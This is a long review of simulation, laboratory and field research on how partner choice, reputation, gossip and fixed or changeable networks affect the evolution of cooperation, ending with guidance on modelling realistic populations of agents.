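Choice also makes it much easier for cooperation to start. Suppose ten of 100 agents are choosy helpers with good scores and the rest are defectors. The ten help only one another, so each receives as much as it gives and earns b − c, or 1, per act, while the defectors earn nothing from them. With random matching and the same benefit, discriminators would need to be at least half of the population to do better than defectors. This explains why Roberts got the same high level of cooperation when the simulation started with only defectors.

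Roberts also suggests that choice relaxes the condition q > c/b, because donors can pick recipients they know about. Suppose a donor has a 10% chance of knowing each candidate's reputation. With 20 candidates to choose from, it has an 88% chance of knowing at least one reputation. The simulations did not test this, since every agent knew all the scores in its group.

However, partner choice removes the penalty for discriminating but adds little reward for it. An unconditional helper who accepts any recipient loses c every turn and keeps a good score, just like a choosy helper. The only difference is that some of its help goes to defectors. When Roberts let choosiness evolve, about half of the agents were choosy, as one would expect if choosiness made little difference to an agent's own payoff. Defectors occasionally invaded, and average cooperation fell to 88%.

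### Cutting links to defectors

Roberts compared choice with random assignment, not with a fixed network. In other models, agents start with a set of neighbours and can replace some of them. *Reputation-Based Partner Choice Promotes Cooperation in Social Networks* (Fu, Hauert and colleagues, 2008) let agents either copy a partner's strategy or drop the partner with the lowest reputation. They replaced a dropped partner with either the most reputable of their partners' partners or a random member of the population. Cooperation could prevail when agents both copied strategies and switched partners by reputation, but it did much worse when they switched partners without using reputations.

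The later paper *Coevolution of Cooperation and Partner Rewiring Range in Spatial Social Networks* (Khoo, Fu and Pauls, 2016) shows how a defector loses its partners. Agents sit on a square lattice and either cooperate with all their partners or defect against all of them. An agent's reputation is the number of times it has cooperated. Two cooperators get 1 each, and two defectors get u each. If only one agent cooperates, it gets 0 and the defector gets 1 + u. These are the payoffs of a donation game with benefit b = 1 and cost c = u, plus u for each player.

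In their main example, every agent starts with 12 partners. The four nearest are permanent, and the agent can replace the other eight. Suppose a lone defector is surrounded by cooperators and u = 0.2. The defector earns 1.2 from each partner, or 14.4 in total. Each of its partners earns only 11, because the defector gives them nothing. If all links were permanent, the defector would do better than every agent around it, and some would copy it.

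With replaceable links, a partner that gets to change a link will drop the defector, which has the lowest reputation.

| Links the defector has lost | Its payoff if u = 0.2 | Its payoff if u = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14.4 | 18 |
| 3 | 10.8 | 13.5 |
| 5 | 8.4 | 10.5 |
| 8 | 4.8 | 6 |

If u = 0.2, the defector has to lose three links before it earns less than a partner that earns 11. If u = 0.5, it has to lose five. It always keeps some income because four of its neighbours are permanent.

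Whether the defector loses its partners before they copy it depends on how often agents change links. At each step, a random agent changes a link with probability w and otherwise considers copying a random partner. With w = 0.2, agents make one link change for every four strategy updates. By the time each agent has acted once on average, the defector has lost about 1.6 links (8 × 0.2), while an average of about 0.8 partners have compared themselves with it (12 × 0.8 × 1/12), and not all of those will copy it. Link changes can therefore protect cooperators even when they are less frequent than strategy updates, because an agent that changes a link always targets its worst partner.

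In the simulations by Khoo and colleagues, cooperation took over and defectors died out at this ratio of one to four, with u = 0.2 and an even chance of finding a highly reputable replacement. But no single ratio is always enough. Fu and colleagues found that agents have to switch partners more often if the temptation to defect is larger or the network is denser. Temptation matters because, as the table shows, a larger one lets a defector lose more links and still benefit from defecting. Density probably matters because agents cut one link at a time, and on a dense network each cooperator may have many defecting partners to drop.

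According to *Quality versus quantity of social ties in experimental cooperative networks*, some theorists expect very frequent partner switching to reduce cooperation, because defectors who lose their cooperative partners can no longer learn from them.

Whether cooperation spreads also depends on how far agents can search for replacement partners. Khoo and colleagues ran one comparison with as many link changes as strategy updates, u = 0.1 and a 10% chance of finding a reputable replacement. Cooperation spread when agents could search the whole population, but eventually failed when they could search only within three steps on the lattice. The limited range allowed at most 24 partners, so successful cooperators could not become hubs for others to copy.

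Fu and colleagues, however, found that cooperation increased when agents more often switched to their partners' partners instead of random strangers. The two results are compatible because a partner's partner may be far away, so repeated switches can take an agent anywhere in the network. Fu and colleagues also compared the most reputable of the partners' partners with a stranger picked at random, so agents who chose a partner's partner had better information.

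Defectors can also use the freedom to choose partners. In the main model by Khoo and colleagues, the chosen partner always accepts a new link, so a defector can link to a reputable cooperator. Even when defectors were rare, global searchers often outnumbered local searchers among them. Defectors cannot do this in Roberts's model, because only donors choose partners and defectors never donate.

Switching partners based on reputation also changes the network. Takács and colleagues describe a model in which agents abandon free-riders and the network becomes highly cohesive. In Khoo and colleagues' simulations with global search, clustering was close to ten times that of a random graph, and some cooperators became hubs. A network's clustering and hubs may therefore result from cooperation as well as cause it.

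Choosing partners by reputation can create structure in a population that has none. Chen, Schick and colleagues (2012) found in *Reputation-Based Conditional Interaction Supports Cooperation in Well-Mixed Prisoner's Dilemmas* that cooperation could evolve without a network if agents decided whether to interact based on reputation, within a tolerance range, and the cost-to-benefit ratio was low enough. Cooperators typically formed several clusters, each around a different level of reputation.

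### Changing whom agents listen to

Agents can also change their links without changing whom they play with. In the model by Peleteiro and colleagues, any two of the 400 agents can meet in the donation game. The links determine whose scores an agent knows and whose strategy it can copy. An agent gives strangers the usual score of 0.

Agents can also join coalitions, whose members share their scores but have no duty to help one another. An agent with the lowest payoff among its neighbours looks for the best coalition or independent agent to join. A coalition's attractiveness is its members' average score multiplied by the natural logarithm of its size. If the average score is 2, a coalition of ten rates 4.6 and a coalition of 100 rates 9.2, so large coalitions with good reputations tend to absorb the rest.

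When an agent rewires, it drops its lowest-scoring neighbour and links to the highest-scoring member of its coalition. The probability that it rewires depends on its neighbours' average score. This probability is 0 if they all have the maximum score of +5, one half if the average is 0, and 1 if they all have −5.

| Mechanism | Small-world network | Scale-free network |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | not reported | uncooperative |
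| Rewiring only | uncooperative | uncooperative |
| Coalitions only | uncooperative | cooperative |
| Both | cooperative | cooperative |

Here "cooperative" means that agents ended up with thresholds of 0 or less. Rewiring alone failed because, without coalitions, agents had no information about possible new neighbours, so they replaced their worst ones with others picked more or less at random. To choose new contacts, agents need information about those they are not yet linked to, which Fu and colleagues provided by letting them learn about their partners' partners.

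With both mechanisms, all agents eventually joined one large coalition. Everyone then knew everyone's score, as in Nowak and Sigmund's original model, where scores are public. The success of this version is therefore evidence that sharing more information helps, not that choosing partners does. Hubs sped up the process on scale-free networks by attracting other agents to their coalition. On small-world networks, rewiring had to create hubs first.

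It is also unclear how stable this cooperation would be. Agents copied their most successful neighbour, and Peleteiro and colleagues describe no mutation that could reintroduce lost strategies. In two of ten runs, the whole population ended up helping unconditionally, so a single new defector could exploit it.

### Choosing the members of a group

In a public goods game, a contributor cannot withhold the benefit from one bad member without withholding it from the whole group. Selecting the members beforehand avoids this. Vilone, Giardini and Paolucci (2014), in *Partner selection supports reputation-based cooperation in a Public Goods Game*, represented agents and groups on a bipartite network. Each agent is a permanent member of one group. Permanent members fill three quarters of each group's places, and guests from other groups fill the rest in every round.

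When groups picked their guests at random, cooperation was lower than in a well-mixed population. When they admitted only guests with positive public scores, as long as any were available, the population of about 200 reached full cooperation in about ten generations, both in groups of 4 and in groups of 20.

Selection was so effective because defectors lost more in guest places than they saved by not contributing. Each contribution costs 1 and gives 0.85 to every member, including the contributor, so its net cost is 0.15. Suppose everyone else contributes. Over the ten rounds of a generation, a contributor plays ten games in its own group and gets about 3.3 guest places. A defector saves 10 × 0.15 = 1.5 in its own group but loses nearly all of its guest places. In groups of 20, each guest place is worth 0.85 × 20 − 1 = 16 to a contributor, so the defector loses about 53. In groups of four,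 each is worth 2.4, so the defector loses about 8.

The benefit of a contribution therefore grows with group size in this comparison. Vilone and colleagues also tested a well-mixed population under a more common assumption, that the total contribution is tripled and then shared. Cooperation fell sharply as groups got larger. The next table applies the tripled contribution to their selection model, again with a single defector among contributors.

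| Group size | Contributor's payoff per generation | Defector's payoff per generation |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 27 | 23 |
| 20 | 27 | 29 |

In groups of 20, the defector would now do better even if no group ever invited it. More guest places could reverse this. If half of each group were guests, a contributor would get about ten guest places and earn 40. So whether selection supports cooperation in large groups depends on how much a place in a group is worth and how many are open.

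Vilone and colleagues also provide one of the few comparisons with fixed neighbours, in which agents on a small-world network formed groups only with their neighbours. Groups of four also reached full cooperation, but after about a hundred generations, or up to thousands in larger populations. Selection therefore seems to have sped up cooperation without raising its final level. In a population of 200, agents played a similar number of games per generation in both versions, about 16 on the small-world network and 13 with selection. The slower progress in larger populations is harder to interpret, because each generation still seems to have had 800 games, in which case an agent in a population of 1,600 would have played only two.

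### Selection without public scores

*Evolution of gossip-based indirect reciprocity on a bipartite network* replaces the public scores with private opinions. Agents either always contribute or never do. After a game, they raise or lower their opinion of each fellow member by one, then talk in pairs about third parties. The listener's new opinion is the average of its own and the speaker's. A group admits a guest if its permanent members' average opinion of that guest is not negative.

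With 200 agents and half of each group's places open to guests, two rounds of games and gossip were enough for contributors to win in groups of 20, while groups of four needed five rounds. A larger group has more members who have met or heard about a given candidate, and each game in a group of 20 gives every member experience of 19 others.

Cooperation died out with only one round of gossip, even when groups could select guests. Giardini and Vilone take this as evidence that selection needs gossip. But groups choose their guests before each game, so with a single round all opinions are still 0, and neither gossip nor first-hand experience can affect the choice. A version with five games and no gossip would show how much agents could achieve with their own experience alone.

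Gossip worked only when agents could choose their partners. In groups of four, cooperation decreased as the number of permanent members rose, and disappeared when all four were permanent. It also declined faster when agents gossiped only with those they had a good opinion of. Such agents can miss useful news from defectors about other defectors.

### Alternatives and the cost of finding them

An agent can avoid a bad partner only if it has a better alternative. In Roberts's groups of four, each donor had three possible recipients, and defectors repeatedly invaded. But groups of ten were almost as cooperative as groups of 100, so a small neighbourhood may offer enough choice. Where agents cannot leave their partners, they need another way to respond to defection. *Motivations to reciprocate cooperation and punish defection* notes that early models without partner choice favoured strategies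 based on sanctions, such as tit-for-tat. Agents can also combine choice with refusal. When Roberts's donors find nobody with a positive score, they use their thresholds to decide whether to give.

Donors may also lose out by searching for a partner. Roberts tested this by giving donors a chance of losing their turn each time they rejected a candidate. When each rejection halved a donor's chance of acting, cooperation was still 80%, and 43% of agents were choosy. When each rejection cut the chance to a tenth, cooperation was 72%.

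This is a fairly mild test, because a helper in Roberts's model loses very little by missing a turn. To avoid negative payoffs, Roberts added 1 to a donor's payoff each time it acted, which offset the cost of helping. A helper therefore earned 0 whether it helped or missed its turn, although missing a turn meant losing a chance to improve its score. We do not know how well choosiness would survive if considering each candidate reduced an agent's payoff.

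In a model by Khoo and colleagues, agents lost some of their payoff when they established distant links. When reputable partners were easy to find, cooperators who searched globally first drove out the defectors. Cooperators who searched only nearby then replaced the global searchers, because they benefited from the same cooperative population without losing any payoff to distant links. Global searchers were most common when agents had a 15% chance of finding the most reputable candidate. Global search was less useful when that chance was lower, and local search worked well enough when it was higher.

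### Newcomers and agents with undeserved reputations

A rule that accepts only agents with good records excludes newcomers, because they have no record. In Roberts's model, choosy donors pass over agents with a score of 0 if they can find someone with +1. A newcomer can solve this by helping once when it is a donor, which lowers its payoff by c. In the model by Vilone and colleagues, a new agent can earn a positive score in its permanent group.

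The problem is worse if an agent must be chosen before it can show that it is cooperative. It is also worse if reputation counts all past acts of cooperation, as in the model by Khoo and colleagues. A newcomer would then look like a lifelong defector and have to catch up with everyone else. Their agents all start at the same time, so the simulations do not show this. Giardini and Vilone's groups admit candidates with a neutral reputation, which is easier on newcomers, but a defector could get back in if it could easily acquire a new identity.

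Agents may also be excluded by mistake. Suppose a listener's opinion of an agent is +2 and the speaker's is +4. If the listener understands correctly, its opinion rises to +3. If it mishears +4 as −4, its opinion falls to −1, so one misunderstanding can turn a good reputation into a bad one. In groups of four, cooperation survived even when listeners misheard almost half of the good reports as bad. Mishearing bad reports as good was more harmful because it let defectors in, and errors in both directions were the most harmful.

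Giardini and Vilone conclude that groups should exclude an agent when in doubt, to promote cooperation. But they measure cooperation by the share of contributors in the population, which does not show how a wrongly rejected contributor fares. Another contributor usually takes its place, so the group loses little, while the rejected agent loses the whole benefit of membership.

Donors who look only at past actions will pass over agents that lack the resources to help, just as they pass over defectors. When Roberts made 10% of the agents unable to help, cooperation with partner choice fell from 96% to 81%. Because reputation in the model depends on reliably helping rather than on being willing to help, the agents that most need help may be the least able to earn it.

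### Competing to look generous

If others choose the most generous agent, an agent has to be more generous than its rivals to be chosen. Suppose two agents compete for a partnership worth 5, and the one that has spent more on helping others gets it. If both have spent 1, either can win by spending slightly more. If both end up spending 2.5 and each has an even chance of being chosen, neither gains anything on average. Roberts and colleagues call this escalation competitive helping, and they cite examples of it from experiments and charitable donations.

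The competition may benefit recipients, who get more help. But agents compete over what observers can see, which is not necessarily what helps most. Roberts and colleagues point out that even a gift worthless to the recipient can work as a signal. They also note that a display of generosity may look calculated, and that some people hide their good deeds or avoid helping in public.

A generous act helps identify good partners if they give up less by it, or gain more from it, than bad partners do. Otherwise bad partners can imitate it. Even when generosity is a reliable signal, competition can concentrate partnerships on a few agents if everyone seeks the partner with the highest reputation, as agents in Khoo and colleagues' model do when they have enough information. Roberts's donors avoid both problems by accepting the first candidate with a positive score. An agent that has helped once is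 then as acceptable as any other, so it has no reason to outdo its rivals.

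## What do people do when their partners are restricted or chosen?

People in laboratory experiments tend to give more to those who have given to others. Claus Wedekind and Manfred Milinski showed this in 2000, when they tested Nowak and Sigmund's image-scoring model with human players. No two players met again with their roles reversed, so a recipient could never return a donor's gift. According to Takács and colleagues, participants paid attention to image scores and decided whether to help based on whether the recipient's score was good.

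An image score records only whether someone helped. In *Reputation-based cooperation* (2015), a substantial fraction of participants, but not all, also consistently considered second-order information, which can show whether a refusal was justified. A real population therefore probably contains several assessment rules at once, as in Yamamoto's simulations.

In *Indirect reciprocity in cyclical networks* (2005), Ben Greiner and Vittoria Levati arranged groups of three or six people in a ring, where each person could help only the next, and tripled whatever each person passed on. A gift could come back only by way of everyone else in the ring, as in the circle that Boyd and Richerson modelled. People did help, but how much depended on the size of the group and whether it stayed together. The ring design doesn't show why they helped. When players decide in turn, someone who has just received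 a gift may pass it on out of gratitude, which would be upstream reciprocity.

### Neighbours who stay the same

The largest experiment on fixed networks found that they did not promote cooperation. Gracia-Lázaro, Ferrer and colleagues (2012), in *Heterogeneous networks do not promote cooperation when humans play a Prisoner's Dilemma*, recruited 1,229 students aged 17 and 18 from 42 schools in Aragón, Spain. They placed 625 of them on a square lattice with four neighbours each, and 604 on an uneven network where most had two or three neighbours and a few had up to 16. In each round, each student made a single choice to cooperate or defect with all their neighbours. From each neighbour, a student earned 7 if both cooperated, 10 for defecting against a cooperator, and nothing otherwise.

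Cooperation followed almost the same course on both networks. It started at about 60%, fell quickly to about 40%, and then slowly settled at around 30%. Players with many neighbours didn't behave noticeably differently from the rest, though there were too few of them for a precise estimate.

The students responded to their neighbours' actions but not to their earnings. Students who had just cooperated were more likely to cooperate again if many of their neighbours had also cooperated. Those who had just defected were no more likely to cooperate in that situation and, if anything, were less likely to. Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues call this moody conditional cooperation.

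This counts against the argument that hubs spread cooperation because others copy their success. But the experiment did not fully test it, because the screen showed payoffs per link to stop players from guessing how many neighbours others had. This hid the large total income of any successful hub.

In a second phase, the students got new neighbours in every round, and cooperation was low from the start. We can't tell whether the changing neighbours caused this, because every student had already played 51 rounds with fixed ones. *Gender Differences in Cooperation*, which reanalyses the data, points out that the students may have learned how to play during the first phase.

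Rand, Nowak and colleagues (2014), in *Static network structure can stabilize human cooperation*, argued that most earlier experiments had offered too small a benefit for the number of neighbours, judging by the rule b/c > k for unconditional helpers. They arranged people in rings where each person had two, four or six neighbours. A cooperator gave up 10 points per neighbour, and each neighbour gained 20, 40 or 60 points, depending on the treatment.

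In their first experiment, 109 students at Yale each had two neighbours, and the benefit of cooperating was six times the cost. Over 50 rounds, cooperation stayed high among players who kept their places on the ring and declined among those whom the researchers moved every round. The second experiment had 1,163 online participants and tested all nine combinations of benefit and number of neighbours for 15 rounds. Cooperation levelled off in the second half of the game in the three combinations where the benefit-to-cost ratio (b/c) was larger than the number of neighbours (k), and kept falling in the other six. When the researchers repeated the first three combinations but moved players every round, cooperation fell there too.

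| | Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues | Rand and colleagues, Yale | Rand and colleagues, online |
|---|---|---|---|
| People per network | 625 and 604 | about 8 | about 24 |
| Neighbours | 4, or 2 to 16 | 2 | 2, 4 or 6 |
| Benefit relative to cost | equivalent to 5.7 | 6 | 2, 4 or 6 |
| Rounds with fixed neighbours | 51 | 50 | 15 |
| What players saw of their neighbours | actions and payoff per link | actions and total payoff | actions and total payoff |
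| Cooperation | fell from 60% to 30% | high and stable | stable only if b/c > k |

### Do the two results conflict?

The Spanish students did not play a donation game, so the 5.7 in the table is a ratio of average benefit to average cost. Cooperating cost a student 3 if the neighbour cooperated (7 instead of 10) and nothing if the neighbour defected, or 1.5 on average. It gave the neighbour 7 or 10 in those two cases, or 8.5 on average. Dividing 8.5 by 1.5 gives 5.7, which is larger than the number of neighbours each player had on the lattice (four). By the rule, cooperation should therefore have succeeded there, but it did not.

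Rand and colleagues acknowledge this and offer two explanations. Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues ran each network only once, which gives two independent observations. The school students may also have experimented more than older players. A cooperator who tries defection breaks up a cluster, so the benefit has to be larger if people often switch for no apparent reason. In the successful online treatments, cooperators whose neighbours had all cooperated still switched to defection 5.1% of the time. Rand and colleagues calculate that with four neighbours, this rate of switching raises the required benefit from 4c to about 5c. If the students switched somewhat more often, 5.7c may not have been enough.

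The students on the lattice also had more reason to switch to defection. A student with four cooperative neighbours earned 28 by cooperating and could have earned 40, or 43% more, by defecting. In the most similar treatment by Rand and colleagues, with four neighbours and a benefit of six times the cost, a player in the same position earned 200 and could have earned 240, or 20% more. The two games are nearly equivalent under the rule, but people may play them differently.

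The size of the networks, however, makes the Spanish result harder to dismiss. By Allen and colleagues' formula for finite populations, when each person has four neighbours, the benefit must exceed 4.04c on the Spanish lattice of 625 people but about 5.5c on the online ring of 24. Cooperation should therefore have been easier to sustain in Spain.

The two experiments therefore conflict over whether a benefit larger than kc is enough. In both, a fixed network often did nothing for cooperation, which also declined in six of the nine online combinations. Other experiments with small benefits had similar results. *Cooperation and Contagion in Web-Based, Networked Public Goods Experiments* (Suri and Watts, 2011) compared five networks of 24 people, ranging from separate cliques, in which all of a person's neighbours are also neighbours of one another, to a random graph. Clustering had no significant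 effect on contributions. Each player had five neighbours, and Rand and colleagues estimated that the benefit was equivalent to only 2.67 times the cost.

In *Consistent Strategy Updating in Spatial and Non-Spatial Behavioral Experiments*, Grujić, Röhl and colleagues (2012) analysed the decisions of 400 people. In 15 groups, people kept their positions on a lattice, while in another 10 they were rearranged after every interaction. The researchers, too, concluded that the way people revise their choices does not promote cooperation on networks.

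### Why might fixed neighbours have helped?

The rule comes from a model in which agents copy successful neighbours, and the Spanish students did not do that. Rand and colleagues therefore suggest that the rule might predict human behaviour because people are willing to cooperate as long as they don't end up worse off than if nobody had cooperated. If b/c is larger than k, one cooperative neighbour is enough to cover the whole cost of cooperating. With four neighbours, for example, cooperating costs 40 points and one cooperative neighbour gives back 60.

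This does not explain the decline in Spain, where cooperators always at least broke even. But it is plausible that people respond mainly to their own earnings. *Reinforcement learning account of network reciprocity* simulates 100 players who learn from rewards. With two neighbours each, they cooperated more on a fixed network than on a shuffled one when the benefit was six times the cost, but not when it was twice the cost. The human results can therefore arise without anyone copying a richer neighbour.

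Direct reciprocity might also explain the cooperation. Moving players every round breaks up clusters of cooperators, but it also prevents players from meeting the same neighbours again. Rand and colleagues reply that players met the same neighbours repeatedly in the unfavourable treatments too, and cooperation still declined. However, direct reciprocity also works better with fewer neighbours and a larger benefit, so we would expect it to succeed in roughly the same treatments as clustering.

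The design made direct reciprocity difficult in all of them, because players had to treat all their neighbours alike. A player who retaliates against one defector also harms one bystander if they have two neighbours, and five if they have six. *Rethinking network reciprocity over social ties* (2018) argues that local interactions promote cooperation by making direct reciprocity possible, and notes that cooperation on fixed networks increases when people can decide separately for each neighbour.

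The same restriction rules out most of what this literature means by indirect reciprocity. A discriminator must be able to help one neighbour and refuse another. And since each player did the same thing to everyone, seeing how a neighbour treated others added nothing to what people had already learned from how that neighbour treated them.

### How often can people change partners?

In a 2011 experiment, David Rand, Samuel Arbesman and Nicholas Christakis let people change their network. *Contagion of Cooperation in Static and Fluid Social Networks* (Jordan, Rand and colleagues, 2013) describes the design and reuses the data. Participants played online in groups of about 20, with a random fifth of all possible pairs linked at the start. In each round, a cooperator gave up 50 points per neighbour, and each neighbour gained 100. After each round, the game continued with probability 0.8.

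In the fixed condition, the links never changed. In the other two, the researchers drew 10% or 30% of all pairs after each round. One member of each pair learned what the other had just done and could then break their link or, if they had none, create one. With 30% of pairs, cooperation remained stable, at around 60% in every round according to a comparison in *Cooperation Survives and Cheating Pays in a Dynamic Network Structure*. With 10%, it declined significantly, as it did on the fixed network.

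A rough calculation suggests why 10% was not enough. At the start, a player has about four neighbours and 15 strangers in the group.

| Per round | 10% of pairs | 30% of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbours who can drop the player | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Strangers who can link to the player | 0.8 | 2.3 |

Cooperating with four neighbours costs 200 points per round. A new cooperative partner is worth 50 points per round, and four more rounds follow on average, so gaining one roughly offsets the cost of one round of cooperation if the link lasts. At 30%, a player has more than two chances per round to attract a new partner, but at 10% a player has less than one.

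The calculation also shows that people initially had more to gain from new partners than to lose from being dropped. This fits the early rounds, when most changes to the network created links. By about the fifth round, players formed and broke links equally often. Jordan and colleagues found that people in the 30% condition were fairly likely to switch from defection to cooperation even if few of their neighbours cooperated. They suggest these people wanted to attract better partners.

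More frequent changes do not help by themselves, though. *Short-Range Mobility and the Evolution of Cooperation* (Antonioni, Tomassini and Sánchez, 2015) reports an experiment in which people could move around a sparsely occupied grid. This had no noticeable effect on cooperation. Clusters of cooperators formed but dissolved within a few rounds, because those at the edges stopped tolerating defectors. A cooperator who moves away from a defector on a grid may also have to leave cooperative neighbours, whereas cutting a link affects only one relationship.

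Who is choosing also matters. In *Prosocial Orientation Alters Network Dynamics and Fosters Cooperation*, Melamed, Simpson and Harrell (2017) classified participants as egoistic or prosocial and placed them in networks with only one type or an even mix of both. They expected partner choice to work only for prosocial people, who attract and keep more cooperative partners. If it worked only by giving selfish people a reason to look cooperative, it should work just as well among egoists. The title reports that prosocial orientation did foster cooperation. Most simulations leave out such differences because their agents have strategies but no underlying preferences.

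### Do people need reputations to choose well?

In the 2011 experiment, people could change a link only after learning what the other person had just done. When more pairs could change their links, more strangers also heard about each action. The benefit could therefore come from partner choice, the spread of information, or both.

*Cooperation, clustering, and assortative mixing in dynamic networks* (2018), by David Melamed and colleagues, separates network structure from partner selection. The networks were either random or clustered, and either fixed or changeable. In some conditions, people knew others' reputations. Each game lasted 16 rounds and had about 25 players, who could pay 50 units to give a partner 100. The paper gives a total of 2,675 participants, while Northwestern University's summary counts 1,979 in 16 conditions. Ohio State University says only 810 people took part, some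 in several games, so the larger numbers may count the same person more than once.

Cooperation was high in changeable networks even when people had no information about reputations. On fixed networks it was just as high if players could treat each partner separately. So the low cooperation in most experiments on fixed networks may be largely due to a rule that players must treat all their neighbours alike. When people can stop helping a single defector, they have less need to cut ties with them.

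Earlier evidence suggests that the option to cut links can raise cooperation even when people can already respond to each partner individually. In *Co-evolution of behaviour and social network structure promotes human cooperation* (2011), participants played a separate repeated game with each partner, and cooperation was higher when they could also break links. They mostly broke links to defectors, which produced clusters made up mainly of cooperators.

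Reputations seem much more important in *The effects of reputational and social knowledge on cooperation* (Gallo and Yan, 2015), where all participants could choose partners. The researchers varied whether people knew what everyone in the group had done, and whether they knew who was linked to whom. Knowing everyone's past actions increased cooperation, and the network became denser and more clustered. Knowing only the links made little difference to cooperation.

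When people knew both, the most cooperative players formed their own community, according to PsyPost's *Cooperative communities emerge in transparent social networks*. They cut their links to less cooperative people and refused when those people asked to reconnect. An interaction inside this community was worth 23% more than one in the less cooperative community. Knowledge of the network thus mainly changed who benefited from cooperation. Unlike the cooperators in Khoo and colleagues' simulations, these players could refuse a link.

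The two experiments' results probably conflict less than they seem to on whether reputations are necessary. People can drop a bad partner using only their own experience, but, like Peleteiro and colleagues' agents, they need to know what strangers have done to find a good partner among them.

*Reputation drives cooperative behaviour and network formation in human groups* (2015), by José Cuesta and colleagues, examines how people combine several past actions into a judgement. Participants played a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma on a network they could change, and saw longer or shorter records of one another's actions. With longer records, cooperators linked more to one another and their links lasted longer. A weighted average of the latest action and the share of past actions that were cooperative described reputations well. The agents on Xia and colleagues' lattice use a score of this form.

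A longer record of players' past moves seemed to go with more cooperation in the studies that *Cooperation Survives and Cheating Pays in a Dynamic Network Structure* compares. In one study, players could see everyone's last five moves, and cooperation began above 80% for almost all rates of link updating, although it tended to fall in the final rounds. But the payoffs and the rules for forming links also differed from those in the 2011 experiment, so the longer record may not be the reason. In one condition of the paper's own experiment, players could fake their reputations. Cooperation survived, but the players who faked their reputations profited from doing so.

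*Know Thy Neighbor* (2014) reports that information can hurt cooperation in dynamic networks if people have to pay for it.

### What each experiment can tell us about the four restrictions

Researchers have isolated the effect of what people hear more cleanly than the effect of whom they meet. In *Reputation Effects in Social Networks Do Not Promote Cooperation*, Corten, Rosenkranz and colleagues (2016) had 156 people play repeated two-person games in groups of six. The conditions differed only in whether players learned the outcomes of all games in their group or just their own. The extra information did not increase cooperation. This may be because players met the same partners repeatedly and could rely on direct reciprocity. Unlike people in Gallo and Yan's experiment, they also could not use what they heard to find better partners.

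The comparison of fixed and shuffled neighbours is harder to interpret, because shuffling both changes who meets whom and removes information about current partners. A player with fixed neighbours knows what each of them did in the last round. After a shuffle, the player knows what the previous neighbours did, but usually nothing about the new ones.

| Experiment | What the researchers varied | What else changed |
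|---|---|---|
| Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues; Rand and colleagues | who meets | knowledge of current partners, repeated meetings |
| Suri and Watts | who meets, through clustering | whether a player's neighbours saw one another's contributions |
| Corten and colleagues | who hears | nothing |
| Rand, Arbesman and Christakis | partner choice | how many strangers heard of each action |
| Gallo and Yan | who hears, and who knows the links | nothing; everyone could choose partners |
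| *Cooperation, clustering, and assortative mixing in dynamic networks* | partner choice and who hears, separately | nothing by design |

None of these experiments restricts whom people copy. Researchers can choose whose earnings participants see, but they can't make them imitate the highest earner. The Spanish students saw their neighbours' payoffs and did not use them. So although local imitation makes a large difference in simulations, there is hardly any experimental evidence that people do it in these games.

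Few experiments change who meets whom while keeping information the same, so we know least about the effect of local matching. Researchers could fix this by showing players the last few actions of each current partner, whether that partner is a fixed neighbour or a stranger. Players should also be able to choose a separate action for each partner, so that they can act on this information. If players with fixed neighbours still cooperated more, better knowledge of their partners could not be the reason. Hiding how each partner had treated the player would also rule out direct reciprocity.

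There is more research on information about others' past actions. *The effects of reputation on inequality in network cooperation games* (2021) searched for experiments that varied this information in networks of at least ten people, and found ten. The games included Prisoner's Dilemmas, public goods games and helping games, so even these experiments are not straightforward to compare.

### Evidence from real communities

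Outside the laboratory, people have usually known one another for years, and their networks reflect earlier choices. *Social networks and cooperation in hunter-gatherers* (Apicella, Marlowe and colleagues, 2012) maps the social networks of the Hadza in Tanzania. These networks resembled those in modern societies in many ways. For example, a few people had many links, and friends of friends tended to be friends. In a public goods game, contributions differed a lot between camps but little within them.

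We would expect this pattern if cooperation formed local clusters. But people in a camp may give similar amounts because they imitate each other, because they chose to live with similar people, or because the camp has its own norm about sharing. A survey at one point in time can't separate these explanations, and only choosing to live with similar people involves partner choice.

The strength of a relationship also affects cooperation. In *Strength of Social Tie Predicts Cooperative Investment in a Human Social Network*, Harrison, Sciberras and James (2011) asked members of a social group to endure physical discomfort to earn money for themselves and for other members. They endured more for people to whom they had stronger ties. Models in which every link is the same omit this effect, and a discriminator who considers only reputation would treat a close friend the same as a distant acquaintance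 with the same reputation.

Takács and colleagues describe studies that found signs of reputation, reciprocity and clustering together among whale hunters in Lamalera, Indonesia, and among Inuit in Canada. A single gift may both strengthen a relationship and improve the giver's reputation, so it is hard to tell which motive led to it. Among the Inuit, norms of giving and returning favours could also entrench the power of people who were already influential.

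People also don't always choose partners for their helpfulness. In Dutch organisations, according to the same review, employees preferred to form ties with colleagues who seemed influential and with those who had shared negative gossip with them. Yet people who gossiped a lot became less popular. A reputation for power or useful information may therefore compete with one for generosity, whereas agents in most simulations look only for generosity.

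*Evidence of direct and indirect reciprocity in network-structured economic games* (2024) provides the most direct field evidence for indirect reciprocity. People cooperated more with those in good standing, as discriminators do. They also exploited those in bad standing, whereas the worst a donor can do in the donation game is refuse to help. The study is correlational, so causation could partly run the other way. For example, people may find it easier to exploit someone who has few allies, and then justify it by speaking badly of them.

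## How should a realistic population of agents be modelled?

A modeller who replaces random mixing with something more realistic has to make at least seven choices, each of which can reverse a result. For each choice, the table lists the error that random mixing tends to cause.

| Choice | Error under random mixing |
|---|---|
| How agents get partners | Agents never meet again or form clusters, so the model usually underestimates cooperation among neighbours. |
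| Who observes an act | If each act has few witnesses, the model underestimates how often a real agent's next partner has heard of it. |
| How errors arise | Modellers often assume public opinions as well, and so overestimate cooperation under stern judging. |
| Whose strategy agents copy | Helpers do not meet the agents who share their strategy, so the model underestimates them under death–birth updating. |
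| Whether the network persists | Defectors always get new partners, so the model underestimates cooperation if real agents can avoid them. |
| How payoffs become fitness | Everyone plays about equally often, so the choice between total and average payoffs seems unimportant. |
| Population size | Witnesses are less and less likely to be future partners, so the model exaggerates the harm of a large population. |

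These errors point in different directions, so a more realistic model may show more cooperation or less.

The chance that an agent's next partner knows about its last act sums up the choices about partners, observers and population size. With ten random witnesses, this chance falls from 58% among 20 agents to 11% among 100. On Neumann's unrewired ring, it is about 64% at any population size.

Local information also reduces the memory that large simulations need. A full table of private opinions among the 20,000 agents that Neumann simulated has 400 million entries, but storing only the opinions they formed takes about 1.4 million. Neumann also warns against comparing a single small-world graph with a single scale-free one, since networks within each family differ greatly. Varying one property within a family, such as the rewiring probability, is more informative.

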